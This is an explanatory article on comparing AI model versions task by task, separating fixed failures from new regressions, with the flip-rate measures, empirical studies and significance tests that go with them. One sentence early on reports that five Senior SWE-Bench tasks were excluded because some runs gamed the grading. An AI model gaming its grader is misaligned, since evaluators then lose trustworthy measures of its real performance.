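# Comparing AI models task by task: fixed failures, new regressions and excluded runs behind a change in mean score

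## What can a change in the mean score hide?

AI models are usually compared on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model attempts every task, the rule marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the share of passes is the model's mean score. When a developer releases a new model, the headline is normally the gap between its mean score and its predecessor's. A reader can work out from this gap how many more tasks the new model solves on balance, but can learn very little from the two means about which tasks it newly solves or whether it now fails some that the old model passed.

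Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark run by Snorkel AI, tests models on the kind of work a senior software engineer does. In July 2026, three models shared first place on its leaderboard with a mean score of 34.7%: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, both from Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tie looked suspicious enough that Ehrenberg (2026) explained it in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*. Each model had solved 33 tasks, but not the same 33. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one.

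Each of the three models solved 33 of 95 tasks. The benchmark has 100 tasks, but five were excluded because of runs that gamed the grading. All three models solved the same 13 tasks, which account for 39 of their 99 successes. The other 60 successes are spread over 42 tasks, so 18 of those tasks must have been solved by exactly two models and 24 by only one. None of the three solved the remaining 40 tasks. On average, two of these models therefore have 19 solved tasks in common, and each solves 14 that the other fails. A team that switched from one to the other would see no change in the mean score but, for an average pair, a different result on 28 of the 95 tasks.

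The exact tie is somewhat accidental. Three days earlier, under the previous scoring set-up, Snorkel AI (2026) had listed the same models at 29.1%, 28.2% and 24.4%. Newer models have since passed all three, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 39.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 36.8% on a later version of the leaderboard. The differences on individual tasks don't depend on a tie, but a tie makes them easy to see because there is no gain in the mean to distract from them.

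### From a run to a mean score

A task is one test item, such as an exam question or a coding problem. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. In Senior SWE-Bench, the model gets a short message like one an engineer might post in a work chat. One message describes a database whose replication lag keeps growing on the production servers until somebody restarts the system, and the model has to find the cause and fix it. For each task, the model submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the project's code.

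Grading reduces the patch to a pass or a fail. On the main measure in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a run passes only if it clears all six gates: prewritten tests of how the software behaves, a further round of validation tests, a rubric, a check for bloated code, a check that the patch follows the project's conventions, and a comparison with an expert's own solution. Older coding benchmarks have a simpler rule. On SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI describes it, the grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One checks whether the problem is fixed, and the other checks whether everything that worked before still works. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the grader may just compare a letter with the answer key.

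Whatever the rule, each run is scored 1 or 0, and the mean score is the number of 1s divided by the number of tasks. This scoring discards some information before any averaging, as the three tied models also show. If a patch only has to work, without passing the code quality gates, Claude Opus 5 scores 62.1% (59 working patches) and the other two score 53.7% (51 each). Opus 5 wrote more working patches but lost more of them at the quality gates, so all three models finished with 33 tasks and the final score doesn't reflect the difference.

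A paired comparison uses each task's score of one or zero instead of the mean. Because both models attempted the same tasks under the same rule, an evaluator can compare their results on each task. This requires the per-task results, which the developer or benchmark operator has but often does not publish. If the two models had attempted different sets of tasks, an evaluator could still subtract one mean from the other but could not pair the results.

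### The fourfold table

An invented comparison makes the bookkeeping visible. Suppose an old model and a new model each attempt the same 1,000 tasks once, and every run yields a valid result. The old model solves 756 tasks, a mean score of 75.6%. The new model solves 796, or 79.6%. Sorting the tasks by both results at once gives four groups:

| Invented comparison | New model solves | New model fails | Total |
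|---|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 696 | 60 | 756 |
| Old model fails | 100 | 144 | 244 |
| Total | 796 | 204 | 1,000 |

The 100 tasks that the old model failed and the new one solves are fixed failures. The 60 that the old model solved and the new one fails are new regressions. Researchers usually call a fixed failure a positive flip and a new regression a negative flip. A flip is any task whose result differs between the two models. As *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) points out, the word "regression" comes from software testing. It means that something that used to work has stopped working, and is unrelated to fitting lines to data.

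Both models fail the last 144 tasks. These are unchanged failures, but a pass-or-fail table doesn't show whether the two models gave the same wrong answer. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) use the same four groups for language model updates. They argue that the both-wrong group also deserves attention because the new model may give a different wrong answer from the old one. A user who had found a way to work around the old mistake then has to find a new one.

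The relation between the table and the mean score takes three lines. Write *B* for the tasks both models solve, *F* for fixed failures, *R* for new regressions and *N* for the number of tasks. Then:

- old mean = (*B* + *R*) / *N*
- new mean = (*B* + *F*) / *N*
- change in mean = (*F* − *R*) / *N*

With the invented figures, the change in the mean score is (100 − 60) / 1,000, or +4.0 percentage points. The 696 tasks both models solve add equally to both scores, and the 144 both fail add nothing to either. The change therefore depends only on the 160 flips, through the difference between the number of fixed failures and the number of new regressions.

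This is why very different updates can produce the same headline. All three rows below have an old score of 75.6% and a new score of 79.6%:

| Fixed failures | New regressions | Solved by both | Failed by both | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 756 | 204 | +4.0 points |
| 100 | 60 | 696 | 144 | +4.0 points |
| 240 | 200 | 556 | 4 | +4.0 points |

With 40 fixed failures and no regressions, a user of the old model loses nothing by switching. With 240 fixed failures and 200 regressions, the new model succeeds on nearly all the tasks the old one got wrong but fails on more than a quarter of those it got right. Most people would want to know which case applies before they switch. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) give an example with smaller numbers in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, where a 1% gain in accuracy may consist of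 6% of cases corrected and 5% newly wrong.

The two mean scores limit how many new regressions there can be. Only tasks the new model fails can be new regressions, and it fails 204, so the number is between 0 and 204. That range is wide because the new model's score is in the seventies, and it would narrow at higher scores. If the new model solved 98% of the tasks, at most 2% could be regressions, though the mean wouldn't show how bad those were.

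*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve other models, reports a real tie much like the invented one. A coding model solved 52 of 150 tasks. Without changing the model, the agent then added instructions to keep edits small, run tests and review the changes, and the model again solved 52. Only 37 tasks were solved both times, so the second run gained 15 tasks and lost 15. Some of those tasks might also have changed by chance if the first run had been repeated without the new instructions.

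*SpatialWorld* (2026), which tests models on spatial tasks in simulated homes, streets and cities, reports a case where the newer model did worse. Of 609 shared tasks, GPT-5 solved 78 and the later GPT-5.4 solved 40, a fall of 6.2 percentage points. That fall hides 14 fixed failures, tasks that GPT-5.4 solved and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 alone solved 52 tasks, so both models solved 26 and neither solved 517.

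### One count of regressions, several percentages

The same 60 new regressions can be reported as 6.0%, 7.9% or 29.4%, depending on the denominator. Researchers have proposed measures for most of the possible denominators, and some of the measures' names overlap.

Dividing the 60 new failures by all 1,000 tasks gives 6.0%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced this measure as the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), in work on image classifiers at Amazon. They had noticed that two copies of the same network, differing only in their random starting values, both reached 78.3% accuracy, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right on half of those images and wrong on the other half, replacing one with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the test images and fixes errors on another 5.2%. Xie and colleagues applied the measure to language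 models the following year, with the same denominator. The measure is convenient because it fits directly into the identity above, where 10.0% of tasks fixed minus 6.0% newly failed gives the gain of 4.0 points.

Yan and colleagues also added a relative version to compare updates with different error rates. The invented new model fails 20.4% of all tasks. If its failures were unrelated to the old model's, it would also fail about 20.4% of the 756 tasks the old model solved, which is 154. It has 60 regressions, or 38.9% of that number. A figure well under 100% means that the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, as one would expect if some tasks are harder than others.

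A person who already relies on the old model cares about what share of its correct answers the new model gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it for them when she no longer should.

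Bansal and colleagues tested this worry with online workers, who played 150 rounds of a game in which they could accept an AI's verdict or pay to work out the answer themselves. Accepting a wrong verdict lost them four times what accepting a right one earned. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the updated AI made new kinds of errors, the workers did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

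For someone in the doctor's position, the relevant tasks are the ones the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of those tasks that the new model also gets right, here 696/756, or 92.1%. The new model fails the other 60, or 7.9%. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) adopted this ratio in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* and named it backward trust compatibility.

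That 7.9% is now also called the negative flip rate. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, cite Xie and colleagues for the negative flip itself but define the rate over the tasks the old model solved. Neither definition is wrong, but a reader who finds "negative flip rate: 7%" in two papers cannot assume that the figures mean the same thing. Multiplying the rate over solved tasks by the old model's mean score gives the rate over all tasks (7.9% of 75.6% is 6.0%), so the two rates are close when the old model was good and far apart when it was poor.

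The third denominator is the number of the new model's failures. Srivastava and colleagues observed that backward trust compatibility can look excellent when the new model is nearly perfect, even if almost all its mistakes are new. For example, if the doctor's software is used on 1,000 patients and all 20 errors of the 98% version fall on patients whom the 95% version got right, trust compatibility is 930/950, or 97.9%, even though all 20 errors are new to her.

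Srivastava and colleagues therefore added backward error compatibility, the share of the new model's failures that the old model also had. It is zero in the doctor's case and 144/204, or 70.6%, in the invented comparison. Cai and colleagues later defined the complement, negative flip impact, as the negative flip rate divided by the new model's error rate. In the invented comparison it is 60/204, so 29.4% of the failures users will now meet would not have happened without the update.

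Software, like people, can rely on a model making only familiar errors. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a company that scans expense receipts and checks them against a list of fraudulent company names, including "G00gle llc.", spelled with two zeros. The check works because the scanner reads zeros as zeros. If a new scanner has better overall accuracy but occasionally reads a zero as the letter O, it can turn the forged name into the real one, and the fraud check will miss it.

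The remaining denominator is the old model's failures. The new model fixes 100 of 244, or 41.0%. This seems an obvious way to measure an update, but Echterhoff and colleagues, who review the earlier measures and credit each to its inventors, list no name for it, probably because this research began with complaints about things that broke. It may be the most interesting figure for a customer who has been waiting for a repair.

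The table shows the measures for the invented comparison and for the *SpatialWorld* results, with GPT-5 as the old model and GPT-5.4 as the new one. The *SpatialWorld* percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | Defined by | Invented comparison | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate, over all tasks | Yan and colleagues | 60/1,000 = 6.0% | 52/609 = 8.5% |
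| Negative flip rate, over tasks the old model solved | Sheng and Lu | 60/756 = 7.9% | 52/78 = 66.7% |
| Backward trust compatibility | Bansal and colleagues; name from Srivastava and colleagues | 696/756 = 92.1% | 26/78 = 33.3% |
| Negative flip impact | Cai and colleagues | 60/204 = 29.4% | 52/569 = 9.1% |
| Backward error compatibility | Srivastava and colleagues | 144/204 = 70.6% | 517/569 = 90.9% |
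| Share of old failures fixed | no settled name | 100/244 = 41.0% | 14/531 = 2.6% |

In the real pair, how serious the regressions look depends heavily on the denominator. GPT-5.4 fails two thirds of the tasks GPT-5 solved. Its negative flip rate, which divides new failures by all tasks, is still only 8.5%, not much above the invented model's 6.0%, because GPT-5 solved few tasks to begin with. Its negative flip impact, which divides new failures by all of the newer model's failures, is 9.1%, against 29.4% for the invented model. This figure is low because GPT-5.4 fails so many tasks that the 52 new failures are a small share of the total.

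Negative flip impact can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the invented new model had fixed 200 old failures instead of 100, with the same 60 regressions. Its mean score would be 89.6% and it would fail only 104 tasks, so the impact would rise from 29.4% to 57.7%. The old model's users would still lose the same 60 tasks, and the percentage would be higher only because there were fewer other failures. The share of old successes lost is a better measure of whether an update breaks existing uses, and it is 7.9% in both cases. Negative flip impact is useful to an engineer who has a list of current failures and wants to know how many of them the update caused.

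No measure of regressions is much use by itself. A developer can reduce every version of the negative flip rate to zero by releasing the old model again, as Yan and colleagues remark, but this would fix none of that model's failures.

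## How often does a better model fail tasks the old one solved?

A new AI model that scores higher on average usually still fails some tasks that its predecessor could do. In a recent test of OpenAI models with 50 runs per task, such tasks made up 4% to 8% of the total. Other studies have mostly found between 2% and 12%, depending on the models, the kind of task and whether each result was based on one run or several.

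### Three OpenAI models, 50 runs per task

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 tasks from three public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level exam questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Each model attempted each task 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, for a total of 135,000 runs. Xu and Wu switched models by changing only the model's name in the request, as a company would if it left its own software unchanged.

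Each model attempts each task 50 times, which gives it a pass rate for that task. Xu and Wu call a task reliably regressed if the new model's pass rate is at least 20 percentage points lower than the old one's (at least ten fewer passes in 50 runs) and the drop is statistically significant. A reliably improved task meets the same conditions in the other direction.

A reliable regression is a little different from a new regression in the fourfold table. A fall in solve rate from 90% to 60% would count as a reliable regression, even though the new model still usually solves the task. A fall from 40% to 10% would also count, even though the old model usually failed the task.

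| Update | Benchmark | Change in mean score | Tasks reliably improved | Tasks reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
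| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The mean score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of tasks reliably regressed. The six comparisons contain 194 reliable improvements and 107 reliable regressions, or more than one regression for every two improvements. (Tasks that appear in several comparisons can count more than once.) In the three comparisons where the mean fell, 6.7% to 10.7% of tasks reliably improved. A company that rejected Sol because of its lower IFBench score would have missed such improvements.

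Depending on the comparison, 54% to 80% of tasks had practically the same pass rate with both models, and another 8% to 25% were too uncertain to classify.

Some changes also cancel out over two updates. On Omni-MATH, 17 of the 100 problems improved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 6 regressed. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, 9 improved and 15 regressed. Comparing GPT-5.4 directly with Sol shows only 10 improvements and 5 regressions, so a customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen fewer changes than one who installed every release.

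The 20-point threshold is a judgment call, but the result doesn't depend much on it. The range for the six rising comparisons would be 4.4% to 9.0% with a 10-point threshold and 3.0% to 7.3% with a 25-point threshold.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters much more. Xu and Wu first tried 30 tasks from each of 11 benchmarks and chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, looking for tasks that at least one model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of the 30 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a popular set of exam questions, met that condition, so an update tested there would probably show far fewer regressions and improvements. Xu and Wu warn against applying their percentages to arbitrary workloads. They also tested only one company's models, and a rate of 6.0% on Omni-MATH represents only six problems.

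### The same update on office work

The upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 looks worse in Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, a July 2026 test on 711 simulated business workflows. Toloka has a commercial interest here because it runs its own model ranking, Toloka Arena. It advertises the ranking at the top of the article, which advises companies not to upgrade based on leaderboards.

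In each workflow, the model handles a case for an airline, a logistics firm, a bank's HR department or a similar organization. It reads the records and the company's policy, decides what to do and changes the database. A run passes only if the database ends up exactly as an expert specified. Each model attempted every task five times.

Toloka tested two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, each at two reasoning settings. All four mean scores were lower than GPT-5.5's at the same setting, by 3.7 and 4.0 points for Sol and by 8.7 and 6.7 points for Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Sol as the new flagship and Terra as a lower-cost option, so part of Terra's loss may only reflect that it is a cheaper model, but that can't explain Sol's loss. However, Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent benchmarks that Toloka checked, so which model is better depends on the test.

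Toloka then looked at the tasks that changed most. In 123 cases, GPT-5.5 passed at least four of its five runs and the GPT-5.6 model passed at most one. The reverse happened in 30 cases. These are 4.3% and 1.1% of the total across four comparisons of 711 tasks each. The changes are much larger than Xu and Wu's minimum of 20 points, and they include many tasks that a customer could reasonably have considered working.

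Toloka had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet read all 153 cases twice. In roughly two thirds of the regressions, GPT-5.6 had taken an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or had written a wrong value. In one travel cancellation, the customer had paid $697, including a non-refundable $35 fee. The failing model correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then refunded $697.

Grading faults caused some of the failures, but leaving out the affected tasks changes no result by more than 0.2 points. The tasks also don't seem to put new models at a disadvantage in general, because eleven other updates from seven companies all raised the mean score. A change in how OpenAI ran its models is harder to exclude. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and says it can't rule out a hidden difference between those periods. But Xu and Wu ran all their models within about two weeks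 and also found Sol behind GPT-5.5 on two of three benchmarks, so timing is less likely to explain everything.

Regressions also occur when the newer model is clearly better at a job on average. Search engine researchers now often ask a language model to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the grading instructions fixed and tried successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human grade more often than version 3.1 did when given the simpler of two sets of instructions, 54.1% against 46.8% on one collection and 62.0% against 58.8% on another. Yu and colleagues still reported 5.7% new regressions.

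The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, even though agreement with the human grades rose from about 23% to 36% on one collection and from 24% to 41% on the other. Some updates also lowered average agreement. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut it from 55.8% to 35.6% on the first collection.

### Smaller open models

Sheng and Lu report the widest spread of results. They tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and measured the share of the old model's solved tasks that the new one failed. The share was lowest, at 2.6% (31 of 1,196 tasks), for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It was highest, at 55.2% (248 of 449), for an update of Mistral on MATH, a set of competition problems, even though the mean score rose by 1.8 points.

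These figures look larger than Xu and Wu's because of their denominator. On MMLU-Pro, the five new models failed 25% to 29% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly, which is 7% to 12% of all 3,000 questions. Sheng and Lu also ran each model only once per task, so a small change in the pass rate could turn a pass into a failure.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) covers two of the same updates, with ten runs on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 but did reliably worse on 10.3% of questions, and Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 but did reliably worse on 12.7%. The corresponding shares of all questions in Sheng and Lu's single runs are close, at 9.2% and 12.2%.

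Cacioli's check against chance is less convincing. When he randomly swapped the version labels, Qwen had fewer than 299 regressions in 95% of the trials, and the real number was only 254. For Llama, the paper gives two numbers that don't match. A rate of 10.3% means 206 questions, but the check uses 270. The limit from the random swaps was 229, which lies between the two.

### Earlier experiments

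Research on regressions in AI models started with simpler systems. Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice and also compared many image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Every update they tried caused some regressions. Even replacing AlexNet, an early deep network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 introduced new errors on about 3% of the images. A smaller update, from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, reduced the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9% but introduced new errors on 4.9% of the images.

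Xie and colleagues then looked at BERT, a language model that developers train further for a specific job, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On that task, replacing the base version of BERT with the large one raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of all answers went from right to wrong, or about eight regressions for each net additional correct answer. Across four tasks and five kinds of update, the average regression rate was never below 1.98%.

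*MUSCLE*, by Echterhoff and colleagues, extends the question to updates of large language models. It also reports negative flips in several pairs of models, meaning tasks that the old model solved and the new one failed. The paper is mostly about a method for reducing them.

### Why regressions arise

The best-established cause of new failures is that retraining a model changes which mistakes it makes. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average error over a large set of examples. Very different weights can reach about the same average, and ordinary training doesn't reward the new model for getting the same examples right as the old one.

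Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network and found that they were equally accurate but wrong on different images. Xie and colleagues found the same with BERT. Changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training, caused regressions on 2.3% to 4.2% of examples in four tasks. On a fifth task, with only about 300 test examples, the rate was 11.4%. Yan and colleagues also found that starting the new model from the old one's weights doesn't prevent regressions.

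These changes may be more common on borderline tasks, where the old model was close to giving a different answer, but they may not be limited to them. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that a small margin makes regressions more likely, because a slight shift in the model can then change the answer.

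This explanation is only partly right. Yan and colleagues found that regressions tended to occur on uncertain images, but many images without regressions were just as uncertain. Sheng and Lu measured how often the old model was less confident on a task that regressed than on one that stayed solved, where chance would give 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was between 0.74 and 0.84, so low confidence was a good predictor of regressions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it was between 0.44 and 0.64, which is not much better than chance. Toloka's 123 cases are also hard to call borderline, since GPT-5.5 had passed at least four of five runs in each.

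Another possible cause is that training a model to improve one skill can weaken another. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. He attributes this to what the developers trained each model on, which is plausible, but he didn't test it by changing the training.

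Yan and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on image classifiers. They trained the old model on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and the new one on all of them, then tested both on images from the original 500. The error rate rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, and the new model got 8.1% of the images wrong that the old one had classified correctly, measured as a share of all the test images. This shows that a model trained on more categories can do worse on the original ones. It doesn't quite show that the model lost a skill, because the new model had twice as many categories to choose from and so more ways to be wrong.

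Some regressions are partly due to the prompt. People often adjust a prompt until it works well with one model, and a newer model may interpret the same words differently. Yu and colleagues traced some of their regressions to newer models that applied the relevance criteria too strictly, gave too much weight to one aspect or matched keywords superficially. In such cases, the new model may be capable of the task, and a revised prompt might fix the regression. Similarly, in Xu and Wu's results, Sol's loss on IFBench nearly disappears when the scoring tolerates small differences in format.

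### Predicting which tasks will regress

If software could identify the tasks a new model is likely to get wrong, it could send them to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested whether such tasks can be identified from information available as soon as the model answers.

They first ranked tasks by risk using the new model's confidence in its own answer. Then they added one signal at a time and checked whether the ranking improved. Some signals came from a single model, such as the gap between its two highest-scoring answers. Others compared the two versions. The most useful of these, likelihood drift, measures how much more probability the new model assigns to an answer than the old model does. A ranking's score is the probability that a task that regressed ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is again no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

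No signal worked well on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and most other signals added little. On the harder maths problems in MATH, confidence scored only 0.57 to 0.68. Adding likelihood drift improved that score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On HumanEval, adding likelihood drift raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update, but these results rest on 17 and 10 regressions respectively and could easily change with more tasks. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single signal.

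These scores also depend on knowing which tasks the old model would have solved, which nobody knows in real use. Without that knowledge, the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. The scores for likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.80 to 0.76 for one Qwen update on HumanEval.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of tasks back to the old model, testing this on three combinations of model update and benchmark. For Gemma on HumanEval, a signal that compares the two versions caught 5 of the 17 regressions and raised the mean score by 1.8 points. In the other two cases, such signals caught about 27% and 31% of the regressions but changed the mean by −0.3 and 0.0 points, because the old model failed some tasks that the new one would have solved. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so even the gain on HumanEval may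 be overstated. The method also needs access to the internals of both models, which customers of closed models such as GPT-5.5 don't have.

### Training against regressions

To prevent regressions while training the new model, a developer can try focal distillation, a method proposed by Yan and colleagues. It adds to the usual penalty for wrong answers a second penalty whenever the new model's output differs from the old one's. In their main experiments, this second penalty was six times as heavy on examples that the old model had got right. Giving those examples more weight without comparing the two models' outputs worked much less well, and on one dataset it increased the regressions.

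The method cut regressions by more than half when the old and new networks had the same design. Yan and colleagues describe its cost as a slightly higher error rate, but their numbers imply a further cost. The share of fixed failures, calculated here from the published error rates and negative flip rates, fell as well:

| Update | Training | Error rate of new model | New regressions | Fixed failures |
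|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| | Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.5% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Larger network and more training data | Ordinary | 23.8% | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.9% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Focal distillation makes the new model more like the old one, but the new model also seems to repeat some of the old one's mistakes. In the last update, the developer would avoid regressions on about 1% of the images but give up fixes on about 5%. That is a lot to give up, though it might still be worthwhile if each regression breaks something a customer depends on.

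Yan and colleagues had better results with ensembles, in which several separately trained networks give a joint answer. With 16 networks on each side, regressions fell to 1.7% and the error rate to 26.0%. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in any one network, so two ensembles differ less than two single networks do. But every answer takes 16 networks instead of one, which the researchers consider impractical on a large scale.

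Distillation had less of a downside for Xie and colleagues, who applied the extra penalty only to training examples where the new model was currently making a negative flip. On average over seven language tasks, this cut regressions by 31% when they retrained the base version of BERT and by 36% when they moved to the large version. Average accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Results varied by task, and retraining with distillation increased regressions from 3.6% to 4.3% on one task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ensembles of five models cut regressions by 56% in retraining the base version but by only 21% in the move to the large one.

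Echterhoff and colleagues instead trained a "compatibility adapter" between the two versions of a language model. Cacioli cites a reduction in negative flips of up to 40%, so most of the regressions remained even in the best case.

The more recent method, from Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, is for image classifiers that must learn new categories. It preserves the margins on the old categories so that correct answers there are less likely to change. Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave the model undertrained on the new categories, which are presumably the reason for the update.

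## How much of the change is chance?

Some of these fixes and regressions are luck. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A benchmark's tasks are also only a sample of the tasks it could have included, and the other model might have scored higher on a different sample. An evaluator needs to know whether a higher mean score reflects a better model and which fixes and regressions would recur in a second test. One run per task is often enough to compare means, but identifying the repeatable fixes and regressions takes many runs per task.

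### Testing the gain in the mean score

In an invented example, the new model solves 796 of 1,000 tasks and the old one 756, a gain of 4.0 points. The standard error of this gain is roughly how much the gain would typically vary if the evaluator ran both models again on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind.

To calculate it, give each task a score of 1 if it is a fixed failure, −1 if it is a new regression and 0 if both models had the same result. The average of these scores is the gain, (*F* − *R*) / *N*. Their variance, which measures how widely they spread, is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every flip has a square of 1 and every other task has a square of 0, so:

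- variance = (*F* + *R*) / *N* − ((*F* − *R*) / *N*)²
- standard error = √(variance / *N*)

With 100 fixed failures and 60 new regressions, the variance is 0.16 − 0.0016 = 0.1584 and the standard error is 1.26 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the gain, from 1.5 to 6.5 points.

Someone who has only the two mean scores can't count the flips and has to treat the models as if they had taken separate tests. The standard error is then √((0.756 × 0.244 + 0.796 × 0.204) / 1,000), or 1.86 points. This is larger than the paired standard error because it doesn't account for the two models' tendency to solve the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 2,190 tasks to be as precise as with 1,000 paired ones.

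In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's own score, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*), where *p* is the mean score. Readers who have only the published means can therefore use this formula to roughly estimate the paired standard error. For the invented old model, it gives 1.36 points, close to the true 1.26.

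McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the flips to check whether a gain could be luck. If the two models are equally good, a flip is as likely to be a fix as a regression, so 160 flips are like 160 coin tosses. The test statistic is (*F* − *R*)² / (*F* + *R*), or 40² / 160 = 10. The *p*-value is about 0.002, so equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in a thousand comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

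The same gain in the mean can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of flips. These are the three invented updates from earlier, all of which raise the score from 75.6% to 79.6%:

| Fixed failures | New regressions | Gain | Standard error | McNemar statistic | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 4.0 points | 0.62 points | 40 | below 0.000001 |
| 100 | 60 | 4.0 points | 1.26 points | 10 | 0.002 |
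| 240 | 200 | 4.0 points | 2.09 points | 3.6 | 0.06 |

With 240 fixes and 200 regressions, a developer could not rule out that the models are equally good.

### Detecting a small loss

The same test can show that a model has become slightly worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* for companies that make a model cheaper to run and hope its answers will be as good as before. A common way to reduce the cost is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits.

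Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, because the company only needs to know about losses. They calculate the exact probability of getting at least the observed number of losses if each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, whereas McNemar's original statistic relies on an approximation.

They tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 25,282 tasks from six benchmarks. One version used 8-bit numbers to store the model's memory of text it had already processed. It failed 1,241 tasks that the original had solved and solved 1,042 that the original had failed, so the mean score fell by 0.79 points (*p* = 0.0000169). On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the same change lowered the score by only 0.29 points, but the drop was still significant in the pooled test (*p* = 0.025).

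Detecting such small drops takes many tasks. With 1,000 tasks and a similar flip rate, a drop of 0.8 points might consist of 49 losses and 41 gains, a split that chance could easily produce.

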